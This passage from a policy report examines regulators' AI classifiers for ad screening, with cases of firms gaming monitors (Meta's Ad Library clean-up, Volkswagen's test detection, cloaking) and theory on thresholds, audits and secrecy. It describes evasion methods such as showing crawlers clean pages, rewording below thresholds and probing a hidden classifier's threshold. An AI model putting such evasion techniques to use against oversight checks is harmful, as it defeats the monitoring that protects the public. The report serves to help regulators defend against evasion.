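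Regulators can plant test cases to measure both the classifier and the whole process. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which is about AI developers that delegate safety checks to AI, suggests planting flaws throughout the material and counting those that neither the software nor the staff catch. Suppose the ASA planted 100 mock ads that broke its rules. If the topic filter kept 80, the classifier flagged 65% of those, and specialists confirmed 90% of the flags, the whole process would catch about 47, although a test of the specialists alone would give a score of 90%.

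Regulators can measure automation bias directly if some of the planted ads comply with the rules but come with a persuasive, mistaken reason for a flag. Someone has to remove the planted ads before a colleague writes to a fictional advertiser.

The easiest measure to collect is the override rate, the share of flags that staff reject. A reviewer who never rejects a flag from a model known to make mistakes isn't really reviewing. Published figures show that staff at the ASA, the German media authorities and the Electoral Commission all rejected most of the flags, which is reassuring by this standard but doesn't prove that they rejected the right ones. If 40 of 100 flags are sound, a careful specialist would reject the 60 bad ones. Someone who rejected 60 at random would have the same override rate but would confirm, on average, 24 bad flags and only 16 sound ones. Regulators therefore need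 to combine override logs with blind checks or planted cases. The logs are more useful if they also record the rule at issue and the time spent on each ad.

Finding missed breaches requires random checks of what the software let through. Similarly, in Colorado's unemployment system, federal and state teams audit a random sample of decisions every quarter, whether or not anyone has complained. The ASA sampled unflagged ads in its alcohol trial, and doing so regularly would show whether recall changes as models and advertising change. The sample should also include ads that the topic filter excluded, because checking only the ads that reached the classifier would miss any alcohol ad that the filter mistook for a restaurant ad.

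## How have firms adapted to being watched by regulators and machines?

There appears to be no public case of a firm changing its content to get past a regulator's own AI classifier. But firms have adapted to other kinds of monitoring. Meta cleaned up the search results it expected officials to check, Volkswagen programmed cars to recognise an emissions test, and listed companies changed the wording of their reports when investors' software began counting negative words.

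Some adaptation is what regulators want. An advertiser that drops the slogan "Gentle on the Waistline" after a warning has complied. If it instead tells drinkers the same thing more subtly, and the classifier no longer flags the ad, it is gaming the classifier, because the ad still breaks the rules.

### Cleaning up what officials search

In 2024 Japanese regulators were upset about scam ads on Facebook and Instagram, some with fake celebrity endorsements made with AI. Meta, which owns both platforms, feared Japan would force it to verify every advertiser's identity. Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026) uses internal documents to describe the company's response.

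Anyone can search Meta's ads by keyword in its public database, the Ad Library. Meta's staff realised that Japanese officials were using the library as a "simple test" of how well the company dealt with scams. The staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find scam ads, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted ads that looked fraudulent from both the library and Meta's platforms. Within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none in the last four days of the effort. A prominent legislator said in an interview that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan did not introduce the requirement.

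Meta then added the method to a "general global playbook" for dealing with regulators in other markets, including the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. Staff built a keyword list for each country "to mimic what regulators may search for". According to the documents, they wanted problem ads to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists".

Meta spokesperson Andy Stone told Reuters that there was nothing misleading about this. He said Meta also removes the ads from its platforms, so fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platforms. Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta fraud investigator, called the practice "regulatory theater".

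Both descriptions can be accurate. Suppose 10,000 scam ads are running and the officials' usual searches return 500 of them. If Meta deletes those 500, it protects the people who would have seen them. The number of scam ads on the platform falls by 5%, but the officials see a drop of 100%. Stone also said user reports of scams had halved in the past year. That is better evidence of a real decline, because users report the ads they come across rather than the ones officials search for.

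The problem was much larger than it appeared from those searches. Meta estimated that it showed users 15 billion scam ads a day worldwide, according to Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads*. That figure presumably counts each appearance of an ad, so it isn't comparable with the number of different ads in the library.

People did the searches in Japan, but a classifier that took its ads from the same searches would have had the same problem. Even a model with perfect recall can't flag an ad that Meta has already deleted. It would have correctly found almost no scams in its sample, and the regulator would have wrongly concluded that the platform had few.

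Meta also made two changes to the library that could affect automated collection. Searches now show only active ads by default, so scams that Meta has blocked no longer appear in ordinary results. Meta's systems also recheck every ad that a new search brings up, so a regulator's software that ran thousands of searches would trigger thousands of rechecks. Users would benefit, but in the next scan of the same ads, the platform would appear to have fewer scams than it did. A regulator could detect this by collecting some ads independently, for example from volunteers' phones, and comparing the two sets.

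#### Taiwan

Taiwan does scan Meta's ads with its own AI system, its digital ministry told Reuters. It also requires large platforms to verify all advertisers. The ministry said stricter rules had cut the rate of investment scam ads by 96% and of ads impersonating someone by 94%. In Meta's own tests, scam ads fell immediately by up to 29% in markets that required verification. The figures cover different kinds of ads and different periods, so they don't contradict each other. If the ministry measured the fall using searches that Meta could predict, its figures would have the same weakness as Japan's test.

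Meta's staff also found that many of the blocked ads had moved to other countries. When an unverified advertiser could no longer reach users in Taiwan, Meta's software showed the ads more often in the other countries the advertiser had chosen. A classifier that scanned only ads shown in Taiwan would make the blocking look successful, even though no one had tried to fool it.

#### Blocking the scanner

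Meta blocked KIVI, a German regulator's classifier, from its platforms. This was a refusal of access rather than gaming, because Meta did not alter any posts to make them look lawful. Unlike the Japanese officials, who had no warning, the German authorities knew they were blocked and could allow for it when they interpreted their results.

On December 3, 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta's handling of scam ads broke the EU's Digital Services Act. The Commission said its investigation had found millions of deceptive ads, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it had taken down 159 million ads in the past year. The reported findings concern how Meta assesses the risk, detects fake accounts and lets users report ads, not its clean-up of the Ad Library.

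### Behaving differently under test

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests. The software used data such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the full emission controls only during a test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

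Regulators used a fixed laboratory test with a published procedure, and no AI was involved. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. Repeating the laboratory test more often would not have revealed it.

#### Cloaking

Some websites show a harmless page to visitors that appear to be automated checkers and a different page to everyone else, a practice called cloaking. For *Cloak of Visibility* (2016), Luca Invernizzi and colleagues examined ten cloaking services, then looked for cloaking in search results and ads on high-risk subjects, such as weight-loss supplements and luxury goods. They found it in 11.7% of the search results and 4.9% of the ads.

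They detected it by visiting the same address while posing as different kinds of visitor and comparing the pages. A difference alone proves little, because honest sites also change their pages between visits, for instance to update a price or suit the visitor's country. The comparison has to separate such changes from a switch to different content.

Platforms' ad checks are another target of evasion. In April 2020 Facebook sued the man behind LeadCloak, alleging that the software service had hidden websites from Facebook's automated ad review, including scams about diet pills and the coronavirus. If the allegations were right, this comes close to gaming a regulator's classifier, since LeadCloak's customers wanted banned content to pass an automated check. But the check enforced Facebook's own advertising rules, not a public code.

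No official or scholarly source seems to document cloaking aimed at a content regulator's scanner. But a site that shows a clean page to crawlers in general may also show it to a regulator's crawler, even if the site's owner doesn't know the regulator exists. This matters most for ads that are harmless in themselves but link to a page with an unlawful claim. If the software receives a clean page, the classifier can correctly pass that page, and no specialist will open the link.

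### Writing for machine readers

The best statistical evidence that firms adapt to machines comes from American company filings, though the machines belonged mostly to investors. The SEC publishes the annual and quarterly reports that companies listed in the United States must file, and hedge funds use software to download and analyse them within seconds.

Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening*, studied about 325,000 company reports from 2004 to 2016. Because they could not directly observe who was reading by machine, they counted downloads by known web crawlers and by any internet address that fetched the reports of more than 50 firms in one day. These downloads rose from about 361,000 in 2003 to 165 million in 2016, when they made up 78% of all downloads.

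#### A new list of negative words

To separate the effect of machine readers from other trends, the researchers used the 2011 publication of a list of words that are negative in a financial context. The list, by finance scholars Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald, became a standard tool for software that analyses company reports. Analysts had long measured tone by counting words from a general Harvard dictionary, which treats "liability" as negative even though the word is usually neutral in a company's accounts.

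If companies write for machines, those with many machine readers should have started to avoid the words on the new list after 2011. They would have had no similar reason to avoid the words on the Harvard list. In simplified form, the researchers estimated this equation for each report:

negative words = β₁ (machine downloads × after 2011) + β₂ (machine downloads) + firm effect + year effect + other factors

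The firm effect controls for companies that always write gloomily, and the year effect controls for years that were bad for everyone. β₁ then measures how much more the heavily machine-read companies changed after the list came out.

A rise of one standard deviation in machine downloads was associated with a drop of 0.09 to 0.11 percentage points in the share of negative words from the new list. That is about one fewer per 1,000 words, compared with an average of 16.3. The share of negative words from the Harvard list did not fall. The thirds of reports that machines read most and least followed similar paths until 2011, then diverged.

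The words that companies cut most included "restatement", "misstatement" and "declined", which became 10% to 35% less frequent. Cao and colleagues' result held when they accounted for actual restatements, restructurings and forced departures of chief executives, which suggests that the drop was not just due to fewer companies having bad news to report as the financial crisis receded.

They also found that companies with more machine readers made their reports easier for software to process, for example by labelling tables clearly. This helps everyone who uses the software, and companies did some of it to comply with an SEC requirement for machine-readable financial statements, which was phased in between 2009 and 2011.

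#### Did it work, and what held firms back?

Most human readers would not notice a change of one word in 1,000, but it could matter to software that ranks thousands of companies by tone. After 2011, tone measured with the new list became worse at predicting share prices. Companies learning to avoid words on the list could explain this, but predictors of share prices often weaken after publication anyway, because more investors trade on them.

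Companies that were about to raise money cut negative words more than others, while those in industries with a high risk of lawsuits cut them less. A company that plays down bad news may have to defend its wording in court. The prospect of a penalty could restrain advertisers in the same way, although an advertiser has much less to lose if the worst it expects is having to amend its ad.

Firms continued to adapt as the software became more sophisticated. In 2018 Google released BERT, a language model that takes account of whole sentences rather than single words. Afterwards, companies whose shareholders were better equipped to use AI reduced the share of sentences that BERT classifies as negative, compared with other companies. This evidence is weaker than the word-list evidence because it covers only 2016 to 2019 and relies on indirect measures of who used AI.

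Some of the adaptation was deliberate. Luke Ellis, then chief executive of the investment firm Man Group, was coached to avoid words and phrases that algorithms could pick up in his speeches. But the statistics can't show what each company intended, or whether any report became misleading.

#### After ChatGPT

Fewer studies have examined the newer language models. Keren Bar-Hava, an accounting scholar, had ChatGPT and Gemini score 80 management commentaries published by 20 large American companies between 2021 and 2024. The scores for how much the texts were written for machines rose over the period. By 2024, more than 60% of the companies scored high both on this measure and on one of possible manipulation, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Risks of Algorithm-Written MD&As* (2025). Features such as structured formatting and an impersonal tone raised the scores, but a careful lawyer would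 also recommend them. Bar-Hava treats the close agreement between the two models as a sign of reliability, but both could be making the same mistake.

*The Influence of AI-Like Text on Responses To Disclosure* compares managers' prepared remarks on earnings calls with their answers to questions on the same calls. After the release of GPT-4 in early 2023, commercial AI-content detectors flagged more text as AI-like in the prepared remarks but not in the answers. Detectors make many mistakes, but a general rise in false positives would probably have affected both parts. The AI-like passages were also more positive and expressed less uncertainty. These results suggest that companies used AI to write, which is different from writing for an AI reader, and the tone may simply be the model's usual style.

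Companies can also disclose less. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* compares companies covered by financial analysts with technical training, who are more likely to use AI, with companies that had no such analysts. After ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the first group cut back on voluntary forecasts relative to the second, by 19.8% of the average forecasting rate. The researchers suggest that AI makes a company's silence less noticeable. When they asked ChatGPT about company forecasts 10,000 times, it often invented one for a company that had issued none, so investors could think a forecast existed. The researchers acknowledge other possible explanations. These companies broke no rule because forecasts are optional, whereas an advertiser cannot lawfully leave out a required risk warning.

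In May 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* reported that some companies were drafting reports so that AI models would miss or play down unwelcome information. It named no company, and its example was a University of Chicago class in which some students try to get a more favourable response from a model by rearranging a report without rewriting it, while others try to undo the effect. The exercise shows that presentation can sway a model, but it is not evidence that companies exploit this.

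A company may not need to rearrange its annual report to keep bad news from affecting a language model's judgment. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) tested how deleting one real disclosure from a company's annual report changed the score a model gave the company as an investment. In a short excerpt, deleting a clearly unfavourable disclosure raised the score by 0.042 on average. In the complete report, deleting a disclosure made no measurable difference, even though the model could find the disclosure for all 20 companies when asked.

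The experiment was exploratory and covered only 20 reports. If the result holds more widely, regulators have less reason to worry about a model's judgment of a ten-word slogan than of a drug company's website, where one misleading claim may sit among dozens of pages. They would do better to ask the model a separate question about each rule ("Does this page state the main risks?") than to ask whether the whole site looks compliant.

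### Checking drafts with AI

Firms can also run a draft through AI before publishing it, as a stand-in for the AI model, person or both that will later examine it. This is an obvious response to AI monitoring in regulated advertising, and vendors promote it. One vendor, Karavel, advises firms to screen every ad, web page and influencer's post before it goes live, according to FinTech Global. Investor relations departments have reportedly tested draft statements on algorithms for years, and DFIN (2026), which sells reporting software, advises companies on tailoring shareholder documents for AI readers. These sources don't show how many firms check their drafts with AI.

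Checking an ad before it runs can help everyone. The ASA ruled against the online pharmacy HealthExpress over a weight-loss ad with a stock photo of an injection pen. A checker that applied the rule against advertising prescription-only medicines to the public could have flagged the photo before anyone saw the ad. The firm would have been complying if it then stopped advertising the medicine to the public, but gaming the check if it replaced the photo and kept promoting the injections through hints that the checker missed.

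A firm's intent does not always show which of these has happened. Suppose an advertiser uses AI to write ten versions of an ad, all with the same doubtful health claim, and publishes one that passes the check. If the checker catches 65% of breaches, as the ASA's model did in the alcohol trial, and each result is independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.65¹⁰, or about 99%. The true chance would be lower because real versions resemble each other. But staff who publish the version that passed may sincerely believe that it complies.

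A firm's checker may also resemble the regulator's classifier. The advertising code and past rulings that the ASA gave its model are public. A firm that gives them to a similar language model will probably get similar answers, including some of the same mistakes. The firm can then learn roughly what the ASA's model would flag without interacting with it.

#### Why the flags look the same

The regulator sees only the published ad, so compliance and gaming can produce identical data. In a hypothetical example, 100 firms each publish one ad that breaks a rule, and the classifier catches 65% of such ads. A representative group of 40 firms then starts checking drafts.

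| | Ads that break the rule | Flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 65 | 35 |
| 40 firms drop the claim | 60 | 39 | 21 |
| 40 firms reword it so that the classifier misses it | 100 | 39 | 61 |

The number of correct flags falls by 40% whether the firms comply or game the classifier, and in either case the regulator could announce that its monitoring had worked. The two cases differ only in how many breaches the classifier misses. If the regulator had scanned 6,000 ads, a random sample of 1,000 unflagged ads would contain about 4 breaches if the firms had complied and about 10 if they had gamed the classifier. A sample of 200 would contain about one breach in the first case and two in the second, too few to tell the cases apart. The specialists who check the sample also have to recognise the reworded claim as a breach.

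During the 2026 World Cup, the UK's ASA reviewed nearly 10,000 pieces of gambling content in four weeks and had 36 ads, about 0.4% of the total, removed for appealing too strongly to under-18s, FinTech Global reports. Gambling firms may have learned to follow the rule, or some may have learned to avoid only the kinds of youth appeal the software recognises. The first explanation seems more likely for large licensed companies, which have compliance departments and could lose their licences, but the count can't confirm it.

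A regulator could learn more from the firm's records than from another scan. Successive drafts would show whether the firm removed a claim after its checker flagged it or kept rephrasing the claim until it passed. They would also help an honest firm show that it had taken the rule seriously.

The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that firms don't game regulators' classifiers, because a successful attempt would leave no flag to investigate. Meta's search clean-up came to light through internal documents, and Volkswagen's software through measurements outside the official test.

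## What happens in theory when firms can adapt, and does secrecy help?

A firm will usually change an ad to escape a flag if escaping is worth more than the change costs. Strategic classification, a field of computer science that studies how people respond to classifiers, starts from this assumption. Work in the field suggests that regulators can limit evasion by relying on features that are hard to fake and by auditing some items at random. Secrecy is less reliable. It protects a keyword list fairly well, but firms can gradually learn what a hidden classifier flags, and large firms can learn it fastest. The evidence is proofs and simulations, many about loan applications, and none of it comes from a content regulator's own data.

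### The basic game

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out the standard version as a game between two players. It opens with an example from school admissions. The number of books in a child's home predicts success at school, but if a school used that number to choose pupils, parents could buy books that nobody reads.

In a regulator's version of the game, the regulator moves first and publishes a classifier. The firm then considers every version it could turn its ad into and picks the best one:

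chosen version = the *y* that maximises *f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*)

Here *x* is the original ad and *y* is a possible new version. Changing *x* into *y* costs the firm *c*(*x*, *y*), which can include sales lost because the new version is less persuasive. The classifier's output *f*(*y*) is 1 if it passes the new version and −1 if it flags it. Going from flagged to passed is therefore worth 2, so the firm changes the ad only if the original is flagged and a version that passes would cost less than 2.

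The regulator can predict how firms will respond, and it looks for the classifier that will sort the most ads correctly after they do. The correct label for an ad depends on its original version, so every change counts as gaming, even if the firm has removed the offending claim. Later researchers dropped this simplification.

Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to build such a classifier when costs have a simple form, as with the books, which each have a price. For costs in general, they proved that even coming close to the best classifier is computationally intractable. They tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the cost estimates were wrong. A regulator would still need a rough idea of what rewording costs an advertiser.

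### What a stricter threshold does

Suppose a classifier scores each ad from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to break a rule, and flags anything above 0.5. A firm has an ad that breaks the rule and scores 0.7. The firm earns 3 units of profit if the ad runs unflagged, and rewording costs 1 unit for every 0.1 it takes off the score. The firm therefore spends 2 units to lower the score to 0.5 and comes out 1 unit ahead, with an ad that still breaks the rule.

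If the regulator lowers the threshold to 0.35, escaping a flag costs the firm 3.5, more than escape is worth. The firm therefore leaves the ad as it is, and the classifier flags it. But the owner of a compliant ad that scores 0.4, which used to pass, must now spend 0.5 on rewording it or accept a flag.

No firm in this example will spend more than 3 units, so no score will fall by more than 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier catches only ads that originally scored above 0.8. The regulator has to set the threshold at 0.2 to catch every ad that originally scored above 0.5. The table assumes that compliant ads' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5.

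| Threshold | Ads that cannot profitably escape | Average cost per compliant ad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Original score above 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.35 | Original score above 0.65 | About 0.2 |
| 0.2 | Original score above 0.5 | 0.9 |

If every firm responds perfectly to a threshold of 0.2, the regulator flags the same content it would have flagged at 0.5 if no firm had tried to avoid being flagged. But compliant firms have borne the cost of adapting.

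In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) call the figure in the last column the social burden, the average cost that deserving people must bear to pass. They prove that, for a broad class of cost functions, an institution can't improve on a classifier that ignores gaming without raising this burden. The most accurate threshold is also the most burdensome of those worth considering, so they recommend that institutions weigh accuracy against burden and usually choose an intermediate threshold.

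They also showed that the burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, and that the gap widens as the institution becomes more accurate. In the example, a small brewery without a copywriter might pay 2 units for every 0.1 it takes off an ad's score. With the threshold at 0.2, it would give up on any compliant ad scoring above 0.35, so the classifier would flag ads that a large brewery would have reworded.

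Human review shifts most of this burden from firms to the regulator's staff. If a specialist will probably clear a compliant ad, the firm has little reason to pay to reword it.

### Features that are hard to fake

A stricter threshold is a blunt response to gaming because it treats all ways of lowering a score alike. The regulator can instead choose which features the classifier uses.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, separate gaming from improvement by asking what a change affects. Gaming changes the classifier's prediction but not the truth. Improvement changes both. They measure the improvement a classifier causes as

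improvement = average true outcome after people adapt − average true outcome before

In the earlier example, 100 firms each run one unlawful ad. A compliant ad counts as 1 and a breach as 0. If 40 firms drop the unlawful claim, improvement is 0.4. If those 40 firms instead reword the claim so that the classifier misses it, the number of flags falls by the same amount, but improvement is 0.

For some rules, the feature a classifier looks for is almost the same thing as compliance. If it looks for a statement of strength in an ad for alcohol-free beer, the simplest way to pass is to state the strength, as the rule requires. A ban on promoting weight-loss injections is easier to evade, because a clinic can remove a brand name or a picture of an injection pen in a minute and carry on selling. Removing the link to the page where customers buy the injections is harder, because the ad would then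 lose its purpose. Hardt and colleagues make the same point about spam that links to malware, which is of little use to the spammer without the link. A regulator that follows the link and checks the page is therefore harder to evade, provided the site doesn't show its crawler a different page.

Choosing features this way requires knowledge of cause and effect, which past cases may not provide. Suppose most of the ads that the ASA has found to appeal strongly to children contained cartoon animals. A classifier trained on them may give high scores to ads with cartoons. If a firm then replaces the cartoon with a footballer children love, the score falls even though the ad still appeals strongly to children. Miller and colleagues proved that designing a classifier that reliably encourages improvement is as hard as discovering which features cause the outcome.

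Their work also shows that a classifier can encourage improvement even if it checks only a feature that has no effect on the outcome, as long as real improvement is the easiest way to change that feature. For example, a link to an official safety leaflet does not make a drug ad balanced, but checking for the link may still produce better ads if the easiest way to include one is to use an approved template that also lists the main risks.

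A regulator that discards every feature firms can fake also loses useful information. A brand name, for example, is a good clue in ads whose authors haven't tried to hide anything. To keep using such clues, the regulator needs another way to discourage firms from faking them.

### Random audits

A firm can fool a classifier by changing the features the classifier uses. In a random audit, a specialist examines the ad itself, regardless of the classifier's score. Random audits can therefore deter firms from evading the classifier, as well as reveal how many breaches it misses.

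Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, add audits to the basic game. In their model, a firm won't fake a feature if

*p* × Δ ≥ *D*

where *p* is the probability that an audit catches the fake, Δ is the difference between getting away with it and being caught, and *D* is what the firm gains by faking compared with its best honest option. Their example is a loan applicant who can earn a credential for 0.6 units or invent some assets for 0.2. Being caught costs 2 units compared with success. With audits at 5%, faking costs 0.2 + 0.05 × 2, or 0.3, and the applicant lies. At 40% it costs 1.0, and the applicant earns the credential. The switch comes at 20%.

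A large fine lets a regulator deter disguised breaches by auditing only a small share of ads. If a firm gains £20,000 from a disguised breach and would lose £1 million if audited, auditing just over 2% of ads is enough, because 2% of £1 million is £20,000.

This calculation assumes that the firm is risk-neutral (it cares only about its average profit) and that an audit always reveals the breach. If specialists recognise only half of the disguised breaches they examine, the rate has to double to 4%. The calculation also assumes that the firm can pay the fine. A firm with only £50,000 can lose no more than that, so the required rate rises to 40%. And if a firm runs 100 such ads but risks only one £1 million fine for all of them, no audit rate will deter it, because it gains £2 million from the ads.

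Auditing 2% of the 60 million ads that the ASA's system processed in 2025 would mean checking 1.2 million ads. At five minutes each, this would take about 60 full-time reviewers for a year. For a project the size of the alcohol trial, which had nearly 6,000 ads, a 2% audit would cover about 120 ads and take about ten hours.

Audits matter most against the firms that are best at evasion. If a classifier catches 65% of ordinary breaches and staff audit 2% of the content it doesn't flag, the chance of catching an ordinary breach is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.02, or 65.7%, so audits add only 0.7 percentage points. If a firm has learned to evade the classifier completely, its chance of being caught is 2%, all of it from audits.

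#### When the regulator cannot fine

The ASA can have an ad withdrawn but can't fine the advertiser. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's terms, a firm that is caught is no worse off than one whose ad never passed, apart from what it spent on disguising its ad.

Suppose an unlawful ad would earn £20,000, disguising it costs £1,000, and the firm has no lawful version worth running. If the regulator catches the ad before it earns anything, the firm loses the £20,000. To deter the firm, the regulator then needs *p* × £20,000 ≥ £19,000, which means auditing at least 95% of ads. If the regulator catches the ad halfway through its run, the firm has already earned £10,000, and even auditing every ad won't deter it.

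The regulator can audit much less often when the firm has a good lawful alternative. If a compliant version would earn £15,000, the disguised ad earns only £4,000 more, and a 20% audit rate is enough to deter it when the regulator acts in time. Clear guidance and quick advice on drafts can therefore reduce the need for enforcement by making compliance more profitable.

Bad publicity can also deter firms as a fine would. If a ruling that named the firm would cost it £100,000 in lost sales, an audit rate of about 17% would deter it even if the ad completed half its run and the firm had no lawful version to run instead. This works only if getting caught is likely to lead to a ruling. Most firms that amend an ad after contact from the ASA never appear in a published ruling, so their expected loss is far smaller.

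#### How much auditing is enough

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti found that when audits sometimes wrongly accuse honest people, the best audit rate is the lowest one that deters gaming. Additional audits would produce more wrong accusations without deterring anyone else.

In the model, a rare audit with a heavy penalty deters as well as a frequent audit with a light one, but its mistakes hit fewer firms and hurt each one more. Suppose auditors wrongly condemn 1% of the compliant ads they examine, and there are 10,000 compliant ads. With a 2% audit rate and £1 million fines, two honest firms pay £1 million each, while with a 20% rate and £100,000 fines, 20 pay £100,000 each. The total is £2 million either way, but a £1 million fine is more likely to close a business. An enforcer that ignores the harm to the wrongly accused will prefer rare audits and heavy penalties, which save staff time. Ebrahimi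 and Franceschetti conclude that society does better with more detection and lighter penalties.

They also found that some evasion will usually remain even when the regulator sets the best audit rate it can. A single rate for everybody deters the firms with the most to lose, such as a licensed bookmaker. But an anonymous seller who can open a new account may continue, and auditing often enough to stop that seller may cost more than it is worth.

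Firms can also switch between methods. If staff audit only the wording of ads, a firm may move its claim into the picture or onto the linked page. Auditing one method achieves little until the others are covered too. When firms have many overlapping methods and the regulator has a fixed number of audits, finding the best way to divide the audits is computationally intractable in general. If there are only a few methods, the regulator can find the best division exactly.

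An advertising regulator has the advantage that any number of ads can pass. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020) compares this kind of setting with one in which applicants compete for a limited number of places. The best audit policy is simple when everyone above a threshold can succeed, and much harder to find when places are limited.

### The case for secrecy

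Regulators can also try to stop firms from adapting by not telling them what the software looks for. The authority for Berlin and Brandenburg told Berlin's state parliament that KIVI's keyword lists are not public so that providers do not "optimise" their content to suit them.

The basic game supports this decision. A keyword is about the easiest feature to change. Someone with the list could replace each listed word with a misspelling or a code word, and KIVI might never collect the post. Publishing the list would therefore bring the cost of escape, *c*(*x*, *y*), close to zero. Without the list, someone writing a post has to guess which words to avoid, and there are more than 1,200 of them.

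Secrecy is easier to justify here than in many other uses of AI by the state. *Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) adopted as Statement 20 in December 2020, distinguishes enforcement from adjudication. In adjudication, agencies must explain their decisions and may need to be more open. In enforcement, their legitimate interest in preventing gaming "could militate against providing too much information" about how an AI system works. An applicant who loses a benefit needs to know why, but a firm under surveillance has no obvious need to know which ads the software will flag.

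ACUS advised agencies to decide to whom they should be transparent, and mentioned courts, Congress and the agencies' own officials as well as the public. It did not endorse blanket secrecy. It also advised agencies not to buy proprietary AI unless people inside and outside the agency would have adequate access to information about it. An agency could follow this advice by showing a keyword list to an independent inspector while keeping it from publishers. The ACUS statement predates regulators' use of large language models, and keeping a model's instructions secret may protect a regulator less than keeping a word list secret.

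### How firms learn a hidden rule

Hardt and colleagues warned that secrecy "is not a robust solution", because information can leak and outsiders can learn about a classifier from its decisions. They accepted that secrecy might sometimes be necessary.

A firm that gets clear feedback can find a classifier's threshold quickly. Suppose it can adjust an ad to any score between 0 and 1 and sees at once whether the classifier flags it. It tries 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the result. Each attempt halves the range in which the threshold can lie, so after seven attempts the firm knows the threshold to within 0.01.

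People can learn how a secret classifier behaves by pooling their results instead of deliberately probing it. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) simulated people who did not know the classifier at first but shared what happened to them. Within 100 shared observations, a fixed classifier had lost all the advantage of secrecy. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) describes how volunteers in Germany donated their data to try to reverse-engineer the secret formula of SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company.

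Content regulators give much less feedback than this. Someone who posts content doesn't see KIVI's flag, only any action that follows from it. If nothing happens, KIVI may not have collected the post, may have passed it, or may have flagged it for a reviewer who then cleared it. Suppose KIVI collects only half of all posts but flags a certain phrase whenever it sees it, and reviewers confirm 90% of the correct flags. Someone who posts the phrase once has a 55% chance of hearing nothing, and the chance of still hearing nothing after five posts is about 5%. Each attempt also means publishing unlawful material where the authority may see it, and a reply may take weeks. Human review therefore partly hides the classifier, although it wasn't designed to.

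The same obstacles favour large firms. A company that runs thousands of ads a year will collect many results without trying and can pay someone to study them, while a café that runs three ads will learn almost nothing. Trade associations and compliance vendors could narrow the gap by pooling firms' experience, but this would also help firms that want to evade the classifier.

A firm that checks its drafts with a language model similar to the regulator's may not need any feedback. Secrecy therefore protects a system like the ASA's less than it protects KIVI's keyword lists, which an outsider can't reconstruct from the law.

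### Honest firms left guessing

Ghalme and colleagues studied what happens when people have to guess the rule from examples. They measured the "price of opacity":

price of opacity = error rate when people guess the rule − error rate when they know it

One study used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a lending website, to simulate how applicants would change details such as the amount they asked for when the lender used a classifier designed to resist gaming. Secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen only a few decisions, and still raised it by about 4 points when they had seen 4,096.

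The error remains because small mistakes in the guess have large effects. Applicants change just enough to pass the rule as they guess it. If their guess is slightly too lenient, they fall just short and fail, along with everyone else who made the same mistake. When applicants had seen few decisions, roughly half of the creditworthy ones who would have passed under an open rule failed because the rule was secret. One simulated applicant would have been approved if she had changed nothing, but most of her contacts had been refused, so she altered her application and was refused too. People with few connections on the site did worst.

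The result depends on the lender setting a strict threshold on the assumption that good applicants would know how to reach it, and then not telling them where it was. In the example above, the regulator would be doing the same if it secretly lowered the threshold to 0.2. Every compliant ad that scores between 0.2 and 0.5 would be flagged, because its owner would see no reason to change it. A regulator that keeps its classifier secret should therefore be wary of using one designed to resist gaming by firms that know how it works. Ghalme and colleagues also found cases in which secrecy reduced errors.

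An honest advertiser is in a better position than a loan applicant, who has no rule to comply with except the lender's classifier. The advertiser can follow the advertising code without knowing anything about the ASA's model. The advertiser can't learn from the code how to avoid a wrong flag, but doesn't need to if a specialist clears the ad. Where a rule is vague or review is poor, the advertiser has to guess, much as the applicant does.

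Secrecy can also make it harder for the regulator to learn. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) examines a decision-maker who keeps updating a classifier while people respond to the versions they remember, as university applicants do when they prepare for last year's admission standard. When people know the current rule and can't meet it, they have no reason to change, so the decision-maker sees them as they are. When they respond to an old rule, they may change in ways that no longer help, and the decision-maker has to guess what they looked like before.

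In the worst case, this multiplies the decision-maker's mistakes by two factors. The first is 1/(1 − γ), where γ measures how long people remember old rules, so a γ of 0.9 gives a factor of 10. The second is the number of different starting points from which people could arrive at the same appearance. These are limits for the most unfavourable sequence of cases, so a regulator shouldn't expect ten times as many errors in practice. They do show that changing a hidden classifier often can harm the regulator, even though it is a natural defence against probing.

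### Partial secrecy

*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) studies options between full openness and full secrecy, in which the decision-maker announces a set of possible classifiers and privately uses one of them. For example, an employer might announce that a coding interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms, so that candidates have to prepare for both.

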